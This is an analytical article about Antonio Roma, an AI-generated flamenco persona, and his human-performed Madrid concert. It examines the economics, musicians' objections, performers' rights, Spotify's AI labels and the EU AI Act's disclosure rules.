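Xataka compares the listing to a theatre bill that prints an actor's name under the character's. The comparison works for people who already know that Antonio Roma is fictional, but others could take him for a songwriter and Amador for the singer of a tribute concert. Either way, buyers learn who will be on stage, and Amador is the only real person named in the listing. Whether this wording satisfies disclosure rules is a separate legal question.

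### Where 12,500 euros might go

Spain charges 10% VAT on concert tickets. If the 25-euro price includes VAT, 1,136 of the 12,500 euros is tax and 11,364 remains. A few free guest tickets, or a capacity slightly below 500, would reduce the revenue slightly.

Several parties have to share what remains. The hall may charge a fixed rent or take a percentage. Gee Ticket, which Infobae describes as the promoter, sells the tickets on its website and may keep a fee or a share. Five musicians must be paid for the concert and rehearsals. Amador comes from Seville and may live there, so there may be train fares and hotel rooms to pay for. The sound engineer, social security contributions and any advertising also have to be paid for. If the songwriters have registered the songs with a collecting society, it will claim part of the box office and pass most of it back to them.

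None of these amounts is public. The label says it wants to use what it saves on recording to pay the people on stage well, but it has not given a figure. The budget is tight, as an invented example shows. Suppose the hall and the promoter together take 40% of the sum after tax, or about 4,545 euros, leaving 6,818. If each of the five musicians gets 1,000 euros, 1,818 euros remain for travel, rehearsal rooms, technicians and contributions, and the label might earn nothing. Paying each musician 500 euros would leave 4,318 euros, but few people would call 500 euros good pay for a concert and several days of rehearsal.

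The ticket money is large for a label that takes in 30,000 to 50,000 dollars a quarter, but most of it will probably go to other people. Criptik Sound may benefit more from the publicity. Xataka argues that a concert with real musicians is one of the few ways left to promote such characters, now that Spotify has begun to keep them out of its recommendations. A film of the evening could also supply the character's accounts with clips for weeks, though no report mentions plans for one.

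### Who bought the tickets

The sell-out seems less impressive next to the character's online audience. On 24 November he had 203,000 monthly listeners and 402,000 Instagram followers, so the 500 tickets amount to one for every 406 listeners or 804 followers. There were also fewer than 500 buyers, since people seldom go to concerts alone. Open saw fans tagging friends under the announcement so that they could go together. If the average order was two tickets, 250 people bought them all.

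But most of his listeners could not have come. The Madrid region has about 14% of Spain's population. If all 203,000 listeners lived in Spain and were spread evenly, about 28,000 would live in the region, or 57 for each of the 500 tickets. If half of the listeners are in Latin America, which is plausible for a Spanish-language singer with a Colombian label, the region would have about 14,000, or 28 per ticket. That is a respectable result for a midweek concert, though the true number of listeners in the region could be well above or below either estimate.

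Fandom is the simplest explanation, and the early sales are the best evidence for it. About half of the tickets had sold by the end of the day El País published its report, when people would have heard of the concert mainly through the character's own account. Fans left hearts and smiling faces under the announcement. They had known the songs for three months at most, but it is plausible that several hundred thousand followers included a few hundred keen fans.

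Press coverage can account for at most the other half, unless there were earlier reports that nobody has since cited. Its share of that half is uncertain, because fans who had waited for payday or for a friend's answer were also still buying tickets.

Curiosity is harder to separate from the other two. Xataka calls Roma the first AI-made flamenco singer to go on stage in Spain, and 25 euros is a modest price to be able to say you were there. Musicians, journalists and people from the record business may have bought tickets for that reason without liking any of his songs. They could also have heard about the concert on Instagram in the first three days, so the early sales don't rule them out.

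Some buyers may be coming to hear Amador. The listing names him, his family is famous, and he has almost 15,000 followers of his own. If one in 150 of them bought a ticket, those buyers would make up a fifth of the audience. His low Spotify figure makes a larger share unlikely, but his relatives and friends alone could fill a few rows.

Gee Ticket could help narrow this down, since a ticket seller usually knows when each order came in, how many seats it covered and often where the buyer lives. A second concert would be a better test, because fans would come back after curiosity and press interest had worn off. There was no second date by the end of November, but that is little evidence either way, because the first had been sold out for only about a week and the label may want to see how it goes.

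## What musicians object to, and the answers they get

The musicians who refused to sing as Antonio Roma have stayed anonymous, and only the label has described their reasons. Other people in Spanish music have objected openly, some to this singer and some to AI-created singers in general.

### Competition for listeners' money

Alberto Arenal is head of innovation at AIE, the society that collects payments for Spain's singers and instrumentalists. He told El País that AI-created artists are a serious problem because they compete with real musicians, according to Sky TG24's *Tutto esaurito al concerto di Antonio Roma, ma il cantante di flamenco*. In *Retos de la IA en la era del streaming musical*, Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2024) had already examined whether the streaming business can sustain songwriters and performers, and how they see AI.

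Criptik Sound answers that it opposes concerts without musicians and gives musicians work. The Madrid concert will employ five people, but a label with human performers would also have paid for studio time. If each of Roma's thirty songs had taken four people half a day, recording them would have provided 60 days of paid work, compared with 20 for five musicians who rehearse for three days and play one concert. But the label might never have offered that work, because it can try out 15 singers only if its failures are cheap.

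The loss of streaming money is easier to trace. Spotify puts most of its royalty money into a pool and divides it roughly in proportion to plays. If the pool is P, all plays together are N and one musician has n of them, her recordings earn

P × n / N

If AI-created singers add r plays and the pool stays the same, her recordings earn P × n / (N + r). If AI-created singers get 2 of every 100 plays, she earns 2% less, even if all her fans keep listening. She avoids the loss only if these singers attract enough new subscribers to enlarge the pool, and few people would probably pay for Spotify because of Antonio Roma. So Arenal is right that AI-created singers compete with human musicians, though it is less clear how much money the musicians lose.

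Journalists most often quote a figure from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. In December 2024 the two organisations estimated that generative AI put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028, with a total loss of 10 billion euros over five years. They forecast how much of each market AI-generated music would take if the law stayed the same, and how much of that would come out of human authors' earnings. According to Xataka's summary, by 2028 such music would account for about 20% of streaming platforms' revenue and 60% of the income of music libraries, which sell ready-made tracks for films and advertisements.

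An invented example shows how shares like these can add up to a 24% loss. A songwriter earns 60 euros from streaming, 10 from libraries and 30 from radio and concerts. If AI takes 20%, 60% and 20% of these, she loses 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 euros out of 100. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed percentages, which nobody could observe in 2024.

Newer data from Deezer give a rough check on the streaming forecast. Fully AI-generated tracks made up about 0.5% of plays there in mid-2025 and 1 to 3% in April 2026. Starting from 2%, the share would have to double about every ten months to reach 20% by the end of 2028, and it has recently grown at least that fast. But Deezer also found in 2025 that bots were behind most of these plays, and it doesn't pay royalties on bot plays, so the tracks' share of royalties is well below their share of plays. The forecast could still come true, but only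 if listening by people grows very fast for several more years.

The 24% figure also concerns songwriters, and Antonio Roma's songwriters are human, if the label's account is right. The act has no human singer or players, and the study was not designed to measure performers' losses.

In September 2025, SGAE, the Spanish authors' society, estimated that AI could cost its members up to 28% of their royalties, or about 100 million euros, by 2028 (ABC Color, *Sociedad de Autores de España expresa preocupación de que la IA reemplace*, 2026). That implies total royalties of around 357 million euros. SGAE campaigns for compensation, so it has an interest in a high number, and "up to" makes the estimate hard to disprove.

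In Miami in October 2026, the lawyer Cristina Perpiñá-Robert, representing SGAE, said the society worries less about licensing than about clients who stop hiring composers because they can use synthetic music. SGAE and similar European societies want users to pay for synthetic music too. The money would support human authors, and a shop that has to pay either way would have one less reason to avoid their songs. The charge makes most sense for background music, which customers barely notice, and would do less about Roma, whose listeners choose him by name.

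SGAE isn't against AI tools. Perpiñá-Robert said that 34% of its members already used AI and were very happy with it. Perpiñá-Robert also said that a song made with AI's help can be copyrighted and registered with the society if it involves human creativity. If Criptik Sound's founders really write the words and tunes, they could join SGAE and collect royalties as authors, like the musicians Roma competes with.

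### Rights in a voice that nobody sang

Spanish copyright law gives the people who perform on a recording rights to payment and control, separate from the songwriter's copyright. It defines a performer as a person who sings, plays, recites or otherwise performs a work. A model is not a person, so nobody holds performers' rights in a generated vocal.

The label, Criptik Sound, is in a better position. The law gives a record producer's rights to the person or company that takes the initiative in first recording a performance "or other sounds". Those last words give the label a good argument that it owns the recordings even though nobody performed on them. A court might still question whether exporting a file from a song generator counts as recording.

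When a radio station or a bar plays a record, it owes a single payment to the performers and the producer, who split it equally unless they have agreed otherwise. AIE distributes the performers' share. It would have nobody to pay for "Un loco", and the rule doesn't specify who gets that share when a record has no performers. Singers also keep a right to fair payment for streaming that they can't sign away, but no singer can claim it for this song. Arenal's members can therefore lose plays to a record that earns them nothing.

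| | Record with a human singer | Antonio Roma's records | Madrid concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songwriters | royalties | royalties, if people wrote the songs | royalties from the box office |
| Singer | fee or royalties, plus performers' rights | nobody to pay | Amador's fee or wage |
| Players | session fees, plus performers' rights | nobody to pay, if AI generated every instrument | fees or wages for four musicians |
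| Label | sales and streaming income, producer's rights | the same, if the law treats it as the producer | any share left after costs |

The second column could change if someone at the label sang a guide track and software then changed the voice into Roma's. That person's phrasing and timing would remain on the record, so he or she might count as a performer. The subtitle of *Singin' in the RAM*, an article on performers' and producers' rights, uses the terms "hybrid artists" and "synthetic producers" for the parties in such cases. The article ends by calling for "creative sovereignty", meaning protection for cultural diversity against business models that only extract value.

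On stage, Amador has the rights that Roma's records lack. The label would need his permission to record and sell the concert, and he and the four players would have a claim on the income from a live album. If the organisers employ them for the night, a decree on performing artists' employment, approved on 22 July 2026, sets the terms. Drafts of the decree had included a clause on generative AI, according to Spain's labour ministry. Público's *El Gobierno impedirá mediante ley orgánica que la IA generativa pueda usarse* (2026) reported in September that the government planned an organic law to bar the use of generative AI in the arts without a contract and payment. Such a law needs an absolute majority in the lower house.

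Such a law could protect Amador if the label ever wanted to train a model on his singing. It would be harder to apply to the existing records, because the voice on them doesn't copy any particular singer with whom the label could sign a contract.

Meanwhile, AIE's AI unit and the Organisation of Ibero-American States presented a voluntary industry code with 35 participating bodies on 26 November, according to Europa Press' *La industria musical exige autorización expresa para clonar voces con IA*. The code binds only its signatories, who must get express, informed permission before cloning a voice or recreating an artist's identity. They must also respect rights holders' decisions about training and avoid catch-all contract clauses, and technology companies must disclose what they trained on. The ban on catch-all clauses is the most useful part for someone like Amador, since a line in a concert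 contract could otherwise sign away his voice for every future use.

The disclosure rule matters because Criptik Sound hasn't named its song generator. The generator's training data could include records by Amador's father and uncles, and the family has no way to check.

European law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. Music companies and AI developers disagree about whether this exception covers training a generative model. In November 2025 a Munich court sided with GEMA, the German authors' society, against OpenAI. It held that a model which had memorised the lyrics of nine songs contained unlawful copies of them, and that the data-mining exception did not apply. The case concerned lyrics, so it did not settle what a singer can demand when a model learns from a voice without reproducing any recording.

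The big record companies have largely moved from lawsuits to licences. By August 2026 Warner, Universal and Merlin, which represents independent labels, had deals with Udio, and Warner had one with Suno, according to La Nación's *Madonna y otros artistas se rebelan contra los estudios*. Sony was still suing both generators. The companies announced these deals before the artists had formally committed. Universal said in July that many had since accepted, but no names are public, and Madonna has refused at any price.

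La Nación notes that labels can probably license the recordings they own for training without asking the artist, though some ask anyway because the subject is sensitive. Madonna can press a label to respect her refusal. That would be much harder for a cantaor who signed over his recordings in the 1970s, or for his heirs, and the record company could be paid for a licence without the family being told. None of Criptik Sound's published replies deals with training, so consent is the objection it has answered least. Any fault would lie mainly with the generator's developer, though, and a label that uses a licensed generator would have a fair defence.

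### Does flamenco need rescuing?

Criptik Sound presents its model as a way to prevent "the extinction of genres like flamenco", which it says the big record companies no longer spend money on. Open gives a milder version, in which the label wants to make styles with little room in the mainstream more visible and does not want to replace singers.

Hipersónica, a Spanish music site, disagrees. According to Xataka's summary, it argues that flamenco is in no danger and that the label fits the music rentier, someone who lives more off owning music than making it. It finds it sad that a cantaor, or flamenco singer, has to pose as a copy of himself to be heard.

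Hipersónica has the better case on whether flamenco is dying out. UNESCO put flamenco on its list of intangible cultural heritage in 2010. Seville has held its flamenco biennial since 1980 and Jerez an annual festival since 1997. A survey for the Andalusian government counted roughly 625,000 visitors who came to the region for flamenco in 2004 and spent more than 500 million euros. That survey is too old to show whether young Spaniards still listen, but a genre that supports this much trade is far from dying out. The big companies haven't ignored pop that draws on flamenco, either. Sony released *El mal querer*, Rosalía's 2018 album built on flamenco, and it made her an international star.

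Some flamenco critics complain of the opposite problem, which could hardly arise if flamenco had no buyers. In *La crítica flamenca, el racismo y el cante gitano*, published by a Gitano foundation on 15 November 2026, Valle describes flamenco as a product for the public and for tourists that commerce and institutions are taking away from the Gitanos.

The label's narrower claim, that flamenco singers struggle to be heard online, is stronger. Amador, for example, has fewer than 500 monthly listeners on Spotify. The Sala Galileo Galilei's trouble finding flamenco projects is weaker evidence, because it shows a shortage of acts for one Madrid club, and many flamenco performers work at festivals or in tablaos, small venues that specialise in flamenco shows.

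If parts of flamenco are at risk, they are more likely to be the old unaccompanied songs that few people can sing well. Antonio Roma's pop songs do nothing to keep these alive. Song generators may even make things worse because AI models favour large commercial catalogues, as Perpiñá-Robert warned. She wants regulation that protects less commercial repertoires. *El canto inextinguible*, an essay in the repository of Andalusia's heritage institute, is more hopeful. It describes a hypothetical algorithm, trained on flamenco, that produces a soleá, one of the central forms of cante, with traditional melodic turns and dissonant jazz harmonies, and presents this as proof of the tradition's vitality. A musician could get ideas from such a soleá, but the example is about what a machine could make, and a living tradition also needs people who can sing it.

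Amador partly agrees with Hipersónica's point about the disguise, which makes it harder to answer. "Right now, people want Antonio Roma, but he doesn't exist," he told El País, according to Il Giornale. He also called the job a pleasure and an honour, and sees the character as a bridge to his own music.

It should be possible to see whether Roma's listeners go on to listen to Amador. If 1% of Roma's 203,000 monthly listeners tried one of Amador's recordings, Amador would gain about 2,000 listeners, more than four times what he has now. The label could link to Amador's songs from Roma's profile at no cost. If Amador still has around 500 listeners by the summer, the concert will have given him a night's work and some press, but not Roma's audience.

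### Duende without a life

Juan Pinilla, a flamenco singer and writer from Granada, has made the fullest case that a machine cannot have duende. He debated the question with the producer MPV Music on 10 November 2025 and set out his argument the next month in ExpoFlamenco's *Can AI have a touch of elf?* (2025), where "elf" is a mistranslation of duende.

Pinilla writes that duende is more specific than emotion or the power to move an audience. The word comes from flamenco and from people for whom singing was a form of survival. He argues that duende needs a body that has aged and felt pleasure and pain, and that it draws on memories that come together in one moment of singing. A machine doesn't suffer, love, fear or age, so in his view it can imitate the form of the song, even beautifully, but has no experience behind it. Pinilla accepts that AI music can move people, though he wouldn't call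 that duende. He says he was moved himself when MPV Music used AI to turn their voices and one of their tracks into something new.

He adds that if AI ever came close to the essence of duende, we would need a new word for it, because duende belongs to the human body. On this view, no recording could count against his conclusion, however good the singing, so he is really arguing about what the word should mean. He has a decent reason to keep the meaning narrow, because if duende covers every sound that gives someone a shiver, it no longer identifies anything specific in flamenco. But we can't tell from his argument whether Roma's records will move a flamenco audience.

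During the debate, MPV Music played a flamenco song he had made with Suno. Pinilla conceded that a cantaor's generated voice could be impossible to tell from a real one, but said he could still hear the difference in the guitar, the rhythm and the clapping, according to Ideal's *¿Puede un ordenador tener duende?* (2025). He joked that he and his guitarist would be out of work in five years. The two men were closer in their views than their roles suggested, since MPV Music insisted that AI cannot create music by itself and only helps an author express a feeling.

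Carlos Jean, a Spanish producer who commented on Roma for Telecinco, objects more simply that AI has no hunches and only repeats things. "Repeats" is too strong, because song generators do produce new melodies. But they tend towards what was typical in their training songs, and a hunch is often a decision to depart from what is typical.

The usual reply is that listeners respond to the sound. Deezer and the polling company Ipsos tested 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% could not tell AI music from human music, according to La Tercera's *IA vs IA (primera parte)*. The test covered the general public and music in general, and people who know cante might do better with a soleá. El Periódico's *Que una canción haya sido hecha con IA y no te importe* (2026) reports a survey by the data company Luminate in which 56% of people were either comfortable with AI-composed songs or indifferent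 to them, and 54% felt the same way about AI vocals. Those who are indifferent support AI music only weakly, but enough to leave a song playing.

People do react when they learn that AI was involved. La Tercera also describes research from Florida International University and Syracuse University in which listeners thought worse of an artist after being told he had composed with AI's help, even when this was false. The music was the same, so only the information changed their opinion. The father in the El País column was devastated when he found out about his blues singer. His son thinks the magic of music comes from a person putting feelings into a melody for others to receive. On this view, the father was devastated because the person he believed had moved him did not exist.

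This is a stronger form of the authenticity objection than Pinilla's, because it implies that fans should drift away once they know. Antonio Roma's haven't yet. His Spotify and Instagram figures kept rising in the days after the character's video admission. But Spotify counts listeners over 28 days, so some of them may have listened before they knew and never returned. Many others had probably guessed already. El Periódico's columnist suggests another possibility, that people can like a song without forming a bond with the artist, and that AI will mostly supply a new kind of easy listening. But followers who tag their friends under a concert announcement seem to want more than easy listening.

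Amador's part in the concert answers most of Pinilla's objection. He has a body and a past, and cantaores have always sung words by other people. If the audience feels duende on 3 February, it will come from him, and it won't show that the records have any. The songs may make duende harder to achieve, since a fixed-length pop chorus leaves less room to stretch a phrase than a cante does. MOW offers a cruder defence, that human pop stars lowered the standard long before AI arrived. Even if they did, flamenco listeners would compare Roma with good cantaores rather than with bad Italian pop.

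Antonio Roma's curls, open shirt and beads are borrowed from Gitanos, which raises a different question of authenticity. The press coverage of him quotes no Gitano organisation, and Valle's article doesn't mention him, but it describes a pattern that fits him closely. Valle writes that others copy and take possession of Gitano traditions, and that the flamenco business has made the genre look more Gitano to please and sell. Even Gitanos, he says, have had to conform to that image to make a living. He traces the cry in the singing to more than six hundred years of persecution. As an AI creation, Antonio Roma has no family that lived through that history.

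Amador is the only member of a Gitano family who has commented on the likeness. He sounded more amused than offended in the remarks Infobae quotes, though he was about to be paid for the likeness. Because he was hired, some of the money from a Gitano image will go to a Gitano performer, at least for one night. The job also puts him close to the situation Valle describes, in which a Gitano artist earns his living by matching an image other people designed.

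## Telling listeners: Spotify's label and the law

In June 2025 a rock band called The Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify. Its songs sounded like American rock of the 1970s, and its profile named four members: Gabe Farrow, Lennie West, Milo Rains and Orion "Rio" Del Mar. None of them existed, and the music came from the song generator Suno. Crazyminds, a Spanish music site, notes that the band had a verified profile even though its members had no social media accounts and no history of concerts. At the time, Spotify's verification tick showed only that someone had claimed the profile.

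It is uncertain how many people the band fooled. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a paper from Duke University, reports more than 850,000 monthly listeners, while *AI impact on the music industry* (2025), a blog post from Madrid's technical university (UPM), reports more than a million. Newspapers were already asking whether the band was real in early July, when its audience was still growing, so many of the later listeners probably came to judge for themselves.

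A man calling himself Andrew Frelon told Rolling Stone, as the band's spokesman, that it had used Suno. He then said that he had no connection with the band and had been hoaxing reporters. A few days later, whoever ran the band's Spotify profile changed its description, which now reads "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction". Until then, listeners had to rely on guesswork and the press, because Spotify did not require the band to disclose its use of AI. Deezer had begun tagging AI-generated albums only in June.

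### Spotify's badges

Spotify first responded by marking real artists with a "Verified by Spotify" badge, introduced in April 2026. Profiles qualify if listeners seek them out over a sustained period, they comply with the platform's rules, and they show signs of a real artist, such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social media accounts. Profiles that mainly represent AI-generated artists were not eligible at launch. Spotify gave no numbers in its announcement, but AI Musicpreneur, a weak source aimed at people who make music with AI, reports a minimum of 10,000 monthly listeners over three months and 1,000 followers.

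If those thresholds are right, only the exclusion of AI-generated artists keeps Antonio Roma from the badge, since he has the audience, the accounts and now a concert date in Madrid. Diego Amador Jr., who is real, would need at least twenty times his current listeners to qualify. Listeners can therefore learn very little from a missing badge about an unfamiliar singer, who may be an AI creation or just not very popular.

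The AI Persona label fills part of that gap. Spotify announced it on 11 August 2026 (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*), three days before Criptik Sound launched Roma. Listeners began to see it in mid-September. Spotify defines an AI Persona as an artist whose public identity represents "an AI-generated photorealistic human". Its reviewers consider the name and pictures on the profile, not how the music was made. A separate system, AI Credits, covers the music, and artists fill it in voluntarily.

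| Mark | Who applies it | What it means | Stated effect on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by Spotify | Spotify | a real artist runs the profile | none |
| AI Persona | the artist or label | the name and pictures present an AI-generated person | left out by default |
| Likely AI Persona | Spotify | the same, in Spotify's judgement | left out by default |
| AI Credits | the artist or label, through a distributor | AI made certain parts of the song | none |

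Gorillaz and Hatsune Miku don't need the label, because nobody mistakes a drawing for a person. But the focus on photorealistic people also leaves large gaps. A real man who releases only AI-generated vocals under his own name and photograph doesn't need the label. A record company could also try to avoid it by replacing a singer's portrait with a sketch or a landscape, although Spotify may review a profile again when its pictures change.

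As well as relying on artists to be honest, Spotify reviews profiles itself, starting with those above certain audience thresholds. It has not published the thresholds, but says that they cover the vast majority of profiles that users visit. Exame's *Músicas de IA no Spotify* (2026) reports that the reviews combine automated detection with human judgement. An artist who receives the "Likely" version of the badge is notified and can either appeal or confirm it, which removes the word "Likely". If the artist does nothing, the badge stays. Spotify also decides the appeals, so a human singer mislabelled because of heavily retouched photographs would have to convince the company that made the mistake.

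By default, Spotify leaves singers labelled as AI Personas out of the playlists its editors compile and out of its automatic recommendations. Xataka reports this correctly but overstates the effect when it writes that only people who already follow these singers can find them. The singers still appear in searches and in playlists that users make, and a link on Instagram still leads to their songs. Following a labelled singer also brings the music back into that listener's recommendations, and Spotify indicates that other signs of interest can too.

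None of the press coverage reports whether Roma's profile carries the label, though anyone can check in the app. He fits the definition, since his pictures show a photorealistic man and his makers admit that AI created him. He also had more than 100,000 monthly listeners by mid-November, and a threshold above that number would exclude many singers whose profiles people visit. He most likely has the label, either because Criptik Sound declared him as AI-created or because Spotify's reviewers identified him.

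### Does the label push such singers onto the stage?

The label appeared in September and tickets went on sale in November, which fits Xataka's suggestion that concerts are among the few ways left to promote such characters. Before the change, recommendations could help them a lot. In May, according to Xataka, the AI-created singer Ruby Black was at the top of Spotify's algorithmic charts in Spain and released a single every Thursday.

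But Roma doesn't seem to have needed Spotify's recommendations. Criptik Sound launched him after Spotify announced the rule, and by 19 November he had more than 180,000 monthly listeners. Most must have found him before the press covered him, since El País had published its article only two days earlier. If his profile had the label by then, he was attracting a large audience without recommendations. If it didn't, the label can't yet have reduced his audience, though the founders may have expected it.

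The rule makes followers more valuable than casual listeners, because a follower can still receive recommendations, but a hall with 500 seats can't produce many. Even if everyone in the audience followed him, they would equal 0.25% of the listeners he had on 24 November. The concert is useful as promotion mainly because newspapers in several countries wrote about it. They did so because it was unusual, so the tenth such concert would get much less attention.

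A concert won't earn Roma the verification badge either, although Spotify counts concert dates among the signs of a real artist. Xataka's explanation would be more plausible if Criptik Sound announced concerts for its other 14 singers, or if labels with AI-created singers booked noticeably more halls after September than before. One sold-out concert is equally consistent with a simpler motive, that several hundred fans were willing to pay 25 euros.

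Tidal, a smaller streaming service, may put more pressure on these labels. Reason Why's *Las plataformas de audio se dividen ante la música* reports that Tidal will start deleting all wholly AI-generated songs, about 29 million, on 9 December 2026. Songs made with some help from AI may stay. Criptik Sound could argue that Roma's songs qualify because people write the words and tunes. That argument would probably fail if Tidal relies on software that analyses the sound, because an AI model generates the vocals and arrangements.

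### Half the uploads, a few per cent of the plays

Tidal's decision concerns songs that hardly anyone plays. Deezer, which publishes the longest series of figures on them, received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) put the number at almost 75,000 in April 2026 and nearly 90,000 by July. These tracks make up more than half of uploads on peak days, but only 1 to 3% of plays.

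*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer's own statement of 13 October, gives the upload figure and the share of plays together, so the gap between them is real, even though Xataka pairs the upload figure for November with the share of plays from April. But the range given for the share, 1 to 3%, is so wide that the share could have doubled since the spring and still be within it.

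Both figures can be true because uploads count one day's new songs, while plays are spread over everything released since recording began. On Tidal, AI made 43% of the songs delivered in the past 90 days but only 6.3% of the whole catalogue. Most new songs, whether human or AI-made, also find no audience. Tidal's head, Robert Andersen, says that 96% of its AI-generated songs get no plays. Spotify pays no royalties on a song until it reaches 1,000 plays, and tracks that are probably AI-generated are ten times as likely to fall short, according to Mediasat's *Spotify pulls over 50 million AI slop tracks from recommendations* (2026).

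Deezer credits its own measures for the low share, since it keeps detected tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists. That must help, but the numbers from Tidal and Spotify suggest that most of these songs would attract few people anyway. Their uploaders often don't want people. On Deezer, up to 85% of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same was true this year, and such tracks have 2% of plays, then genuine listening comes to

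2% × (1 − 0.85) = 0.3%

of the total. "Un loco", with almost two million plays on Spotify, is a rare exception.

All of these figures depend on detection software. Deezer's looks for traces that generators leave in the sound and that people normally can't hear. The company reports that the software misses about two AI-generated tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. Deezer sells the software, so it has an interest in reporting low error rates. Even if the software wrongly flagged ten times as many human tracks as reported, that would be fewer than 90 among 90,000, which would hardly change the overall figures, though it would matter a great deal to the musicians concerned.

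A few AI-generated songs can still reach a lot of people. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. This fits with a tiny share of listening. Suppose that 0.4% of the songs people save are AI-generated, and that someone has saved 210 songs. The chance that at least one of them is AI-generated is

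1 − (1 − 0.004)²¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The new subscribers were a different group, so the two percentages can't show how many users were wrong, but many must have been.

### What Article 50 requires

A streaming service can choose its own rules, but the European Union's AI Act applies both there and on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, where Roma's picture also appears. Article 50 of the Act gives separate duties to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, the people and companies that use them for more than private purposes.

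Providers must ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text contain a machine-readable mark. For a song, this could be a watermark, an inaudible pattern that software can detect. The mark must be as robust as technically feasible. The duty also covers providers of free, open models. It does not require Spotify or anyone else to read the mark and show listeners a notice.

The Act requires deployers to disclose deep fakes, which it defines as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Deployers must tell people clearly, no later than when they first see or hear the content. If the work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, the deployer must still disclose that it contains such material, but may do so in a way that doesn't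 spoil the work, such as in the credits of a film.

The EU amended the Act this summer with Regulation 2026/1744, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI, in some cases until August 2028. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* warns against assuming that everything was postponed, because the amendment leaves Article 50 largely untouched. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the transparency rules, including the one on deep fakes, apply from that date.

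The only delay that affects music is for the machine-readable mark. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while newer ones had to do so at once. That was the last grace period, so all of Article 50 is in force today, 6 December. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that nobody has to mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August. The European Commission has also issued guidelines and a voluntary code of practice.

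Both of Roma's albums came out inside the grace period. If Criptik Sound made them with a song generator that was already on sale in July, the albums may lawfully contain no mark. They would need one if the label used a system released after 2 August, which would include Suno v6 if a new version counts as a new system. Any song the label generates now should contain a mark, whichever generator it uses.

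Spain has been preparing a law to enforce the Act. The government approved a first draft in March 2025, but parliament still had to vote on it. Under the draft, failing to label deep fakes is a serious offence, with fines of up to 7.5 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover. The duty to disclose doesn't depend on that vote, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state. The national law mainly determines which authorities carry out inspections and impose fines.

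Fines for a company of Criptik Sound's size are modest. The AI Act caps fines for breaching Article 50 at 15 million euros or 3% of annual turnover, and the lower of the two applies to small companies. If the label takes in 30,000 to 50,000 dollars a quarter, or 120,000 to 200,000 a year, its maximum fine would be 3,600 to 6,000 dollars, about what "Un loco" has probably earned on Spotify since August.

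### Is Antonio Roma a deep fake?

The definition was written with fake videos of politicians and celebrities in mind, and it fits an invented man badly. Roma's pictures easily meet the requirement to appear authentic, because so many people asked whether he was real. It is harder to say whether they meet the requirement that content "resembles existing persons". On a narrow reading, an image must resemble a particular person, and the label has not named anyone as the basis for Roma. On a broad reading, it is enough that he looks like a real human being or stands in a real street.

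The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary sense of the words, because "existing" would add nothing if any realistic human figure counted. But the Spanish government gave the broad reading some support when it presented its draft in 2025, describing deep fakes as content that shows "real or non-existent" people doing things they never did. That description fits Roma, although a government's summary of a national draft can't widen a definition in EU law.

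Criptik Sound has also weakened its own position slightly by announcing, on the character's account, that he and Amador look strikingly alike. The label has thus acknowledged that its pictures resemble an existing person. A court would probably treat the resemblance as a coincidence, since people are unlikely to mistake Roma's holiday photos for Amador's. It would be harder to dismiss if the label began adjusting Roma's face to match Amador's.

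If the broad reading is right, the label had to disclose from the launch on 14 August, because the rule had already applied for twelve days. The video in which the character says he is not human came with the concert announcement in November, which would be three months late. According to Infobae, he calls himself a concept and "a universe of emotions" created with the help of artificial intelligence, then credits human composers, musicians and producers. That leaves little doubt. Telecinco quotes a vaguer line from the same account, that not being flesh and blood doesn't mean he isn't real, which a follower could take as a joke.

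The timing is still a problem because someone who discovers Roma through another clip may never see that video. A line in the account's description and a short notice on each new post would reach these people and take little effort. The lighter duty for artistic works would allow this for the songs and music videos, which are obviously creative. It less clearly covers the everyday photographs that Giornale di Brescia describes, which would be hard to call evidently fictional.

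On the narrow reading, Article 50 requires none of this from Criptik Sound, and only the provider of the generator has a duty. But on either reading, if software answers fans' messages in Roma's name, they must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI. The rule doesn't apply if employees type the answers as the character.

### The listing that mentions only technology

Article 50 doesn't apply to the phrase "with the help of technology" in the Sala Galileo Galilei's listing, because the article's deep-fake rule covers images, audio and video, and its text rule covers AI-generated text on matters of public interest. It also doesn't apply to the singing on 3 February, because Amador will sing himself. It could apply to an AI-generated portrait on the poster, on the broad reading.

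Consumer law is more relevant. A 2005 EU directive, which Spain has written into its unfair competition law, bans misleading omissions. A trader breaks the ban by leaving out or obscuring information that the average consumer needs, if this is likely to lead the consumer to buy something they otherwise wouldn't. The duty to provide that information would fall first on the hall and on Gee Ticket, which sells the tickets.

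The listing passes the most important part of this test because it correctly names Amador as the person who will perform. A buyer who expected to see the man from the videos could still have a complaint, because "technology" is the sort of vague word the directive is meant to prevent. The hall can't cite lack of space, because the listing is on a web page and "artificial intelligence" is only one word longer.

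Such a buyer would then have to show that the missing words matter to the average consumer. Some people refuse on principle to pay for AI music and would not have bought a ticket if the listing had included those words. But the average fan of Roma's songs may not care, and many had probably seen the admission before they bought. In Wendel's report on the 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users say they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity. Streaming a song costs much less than a 25-euro ticket, but the figure still makes it harder to argue that most buyers would have stayed away. A claim over this listing would probably fail, and the hall could remove the remaining risk by correcting the text before February.

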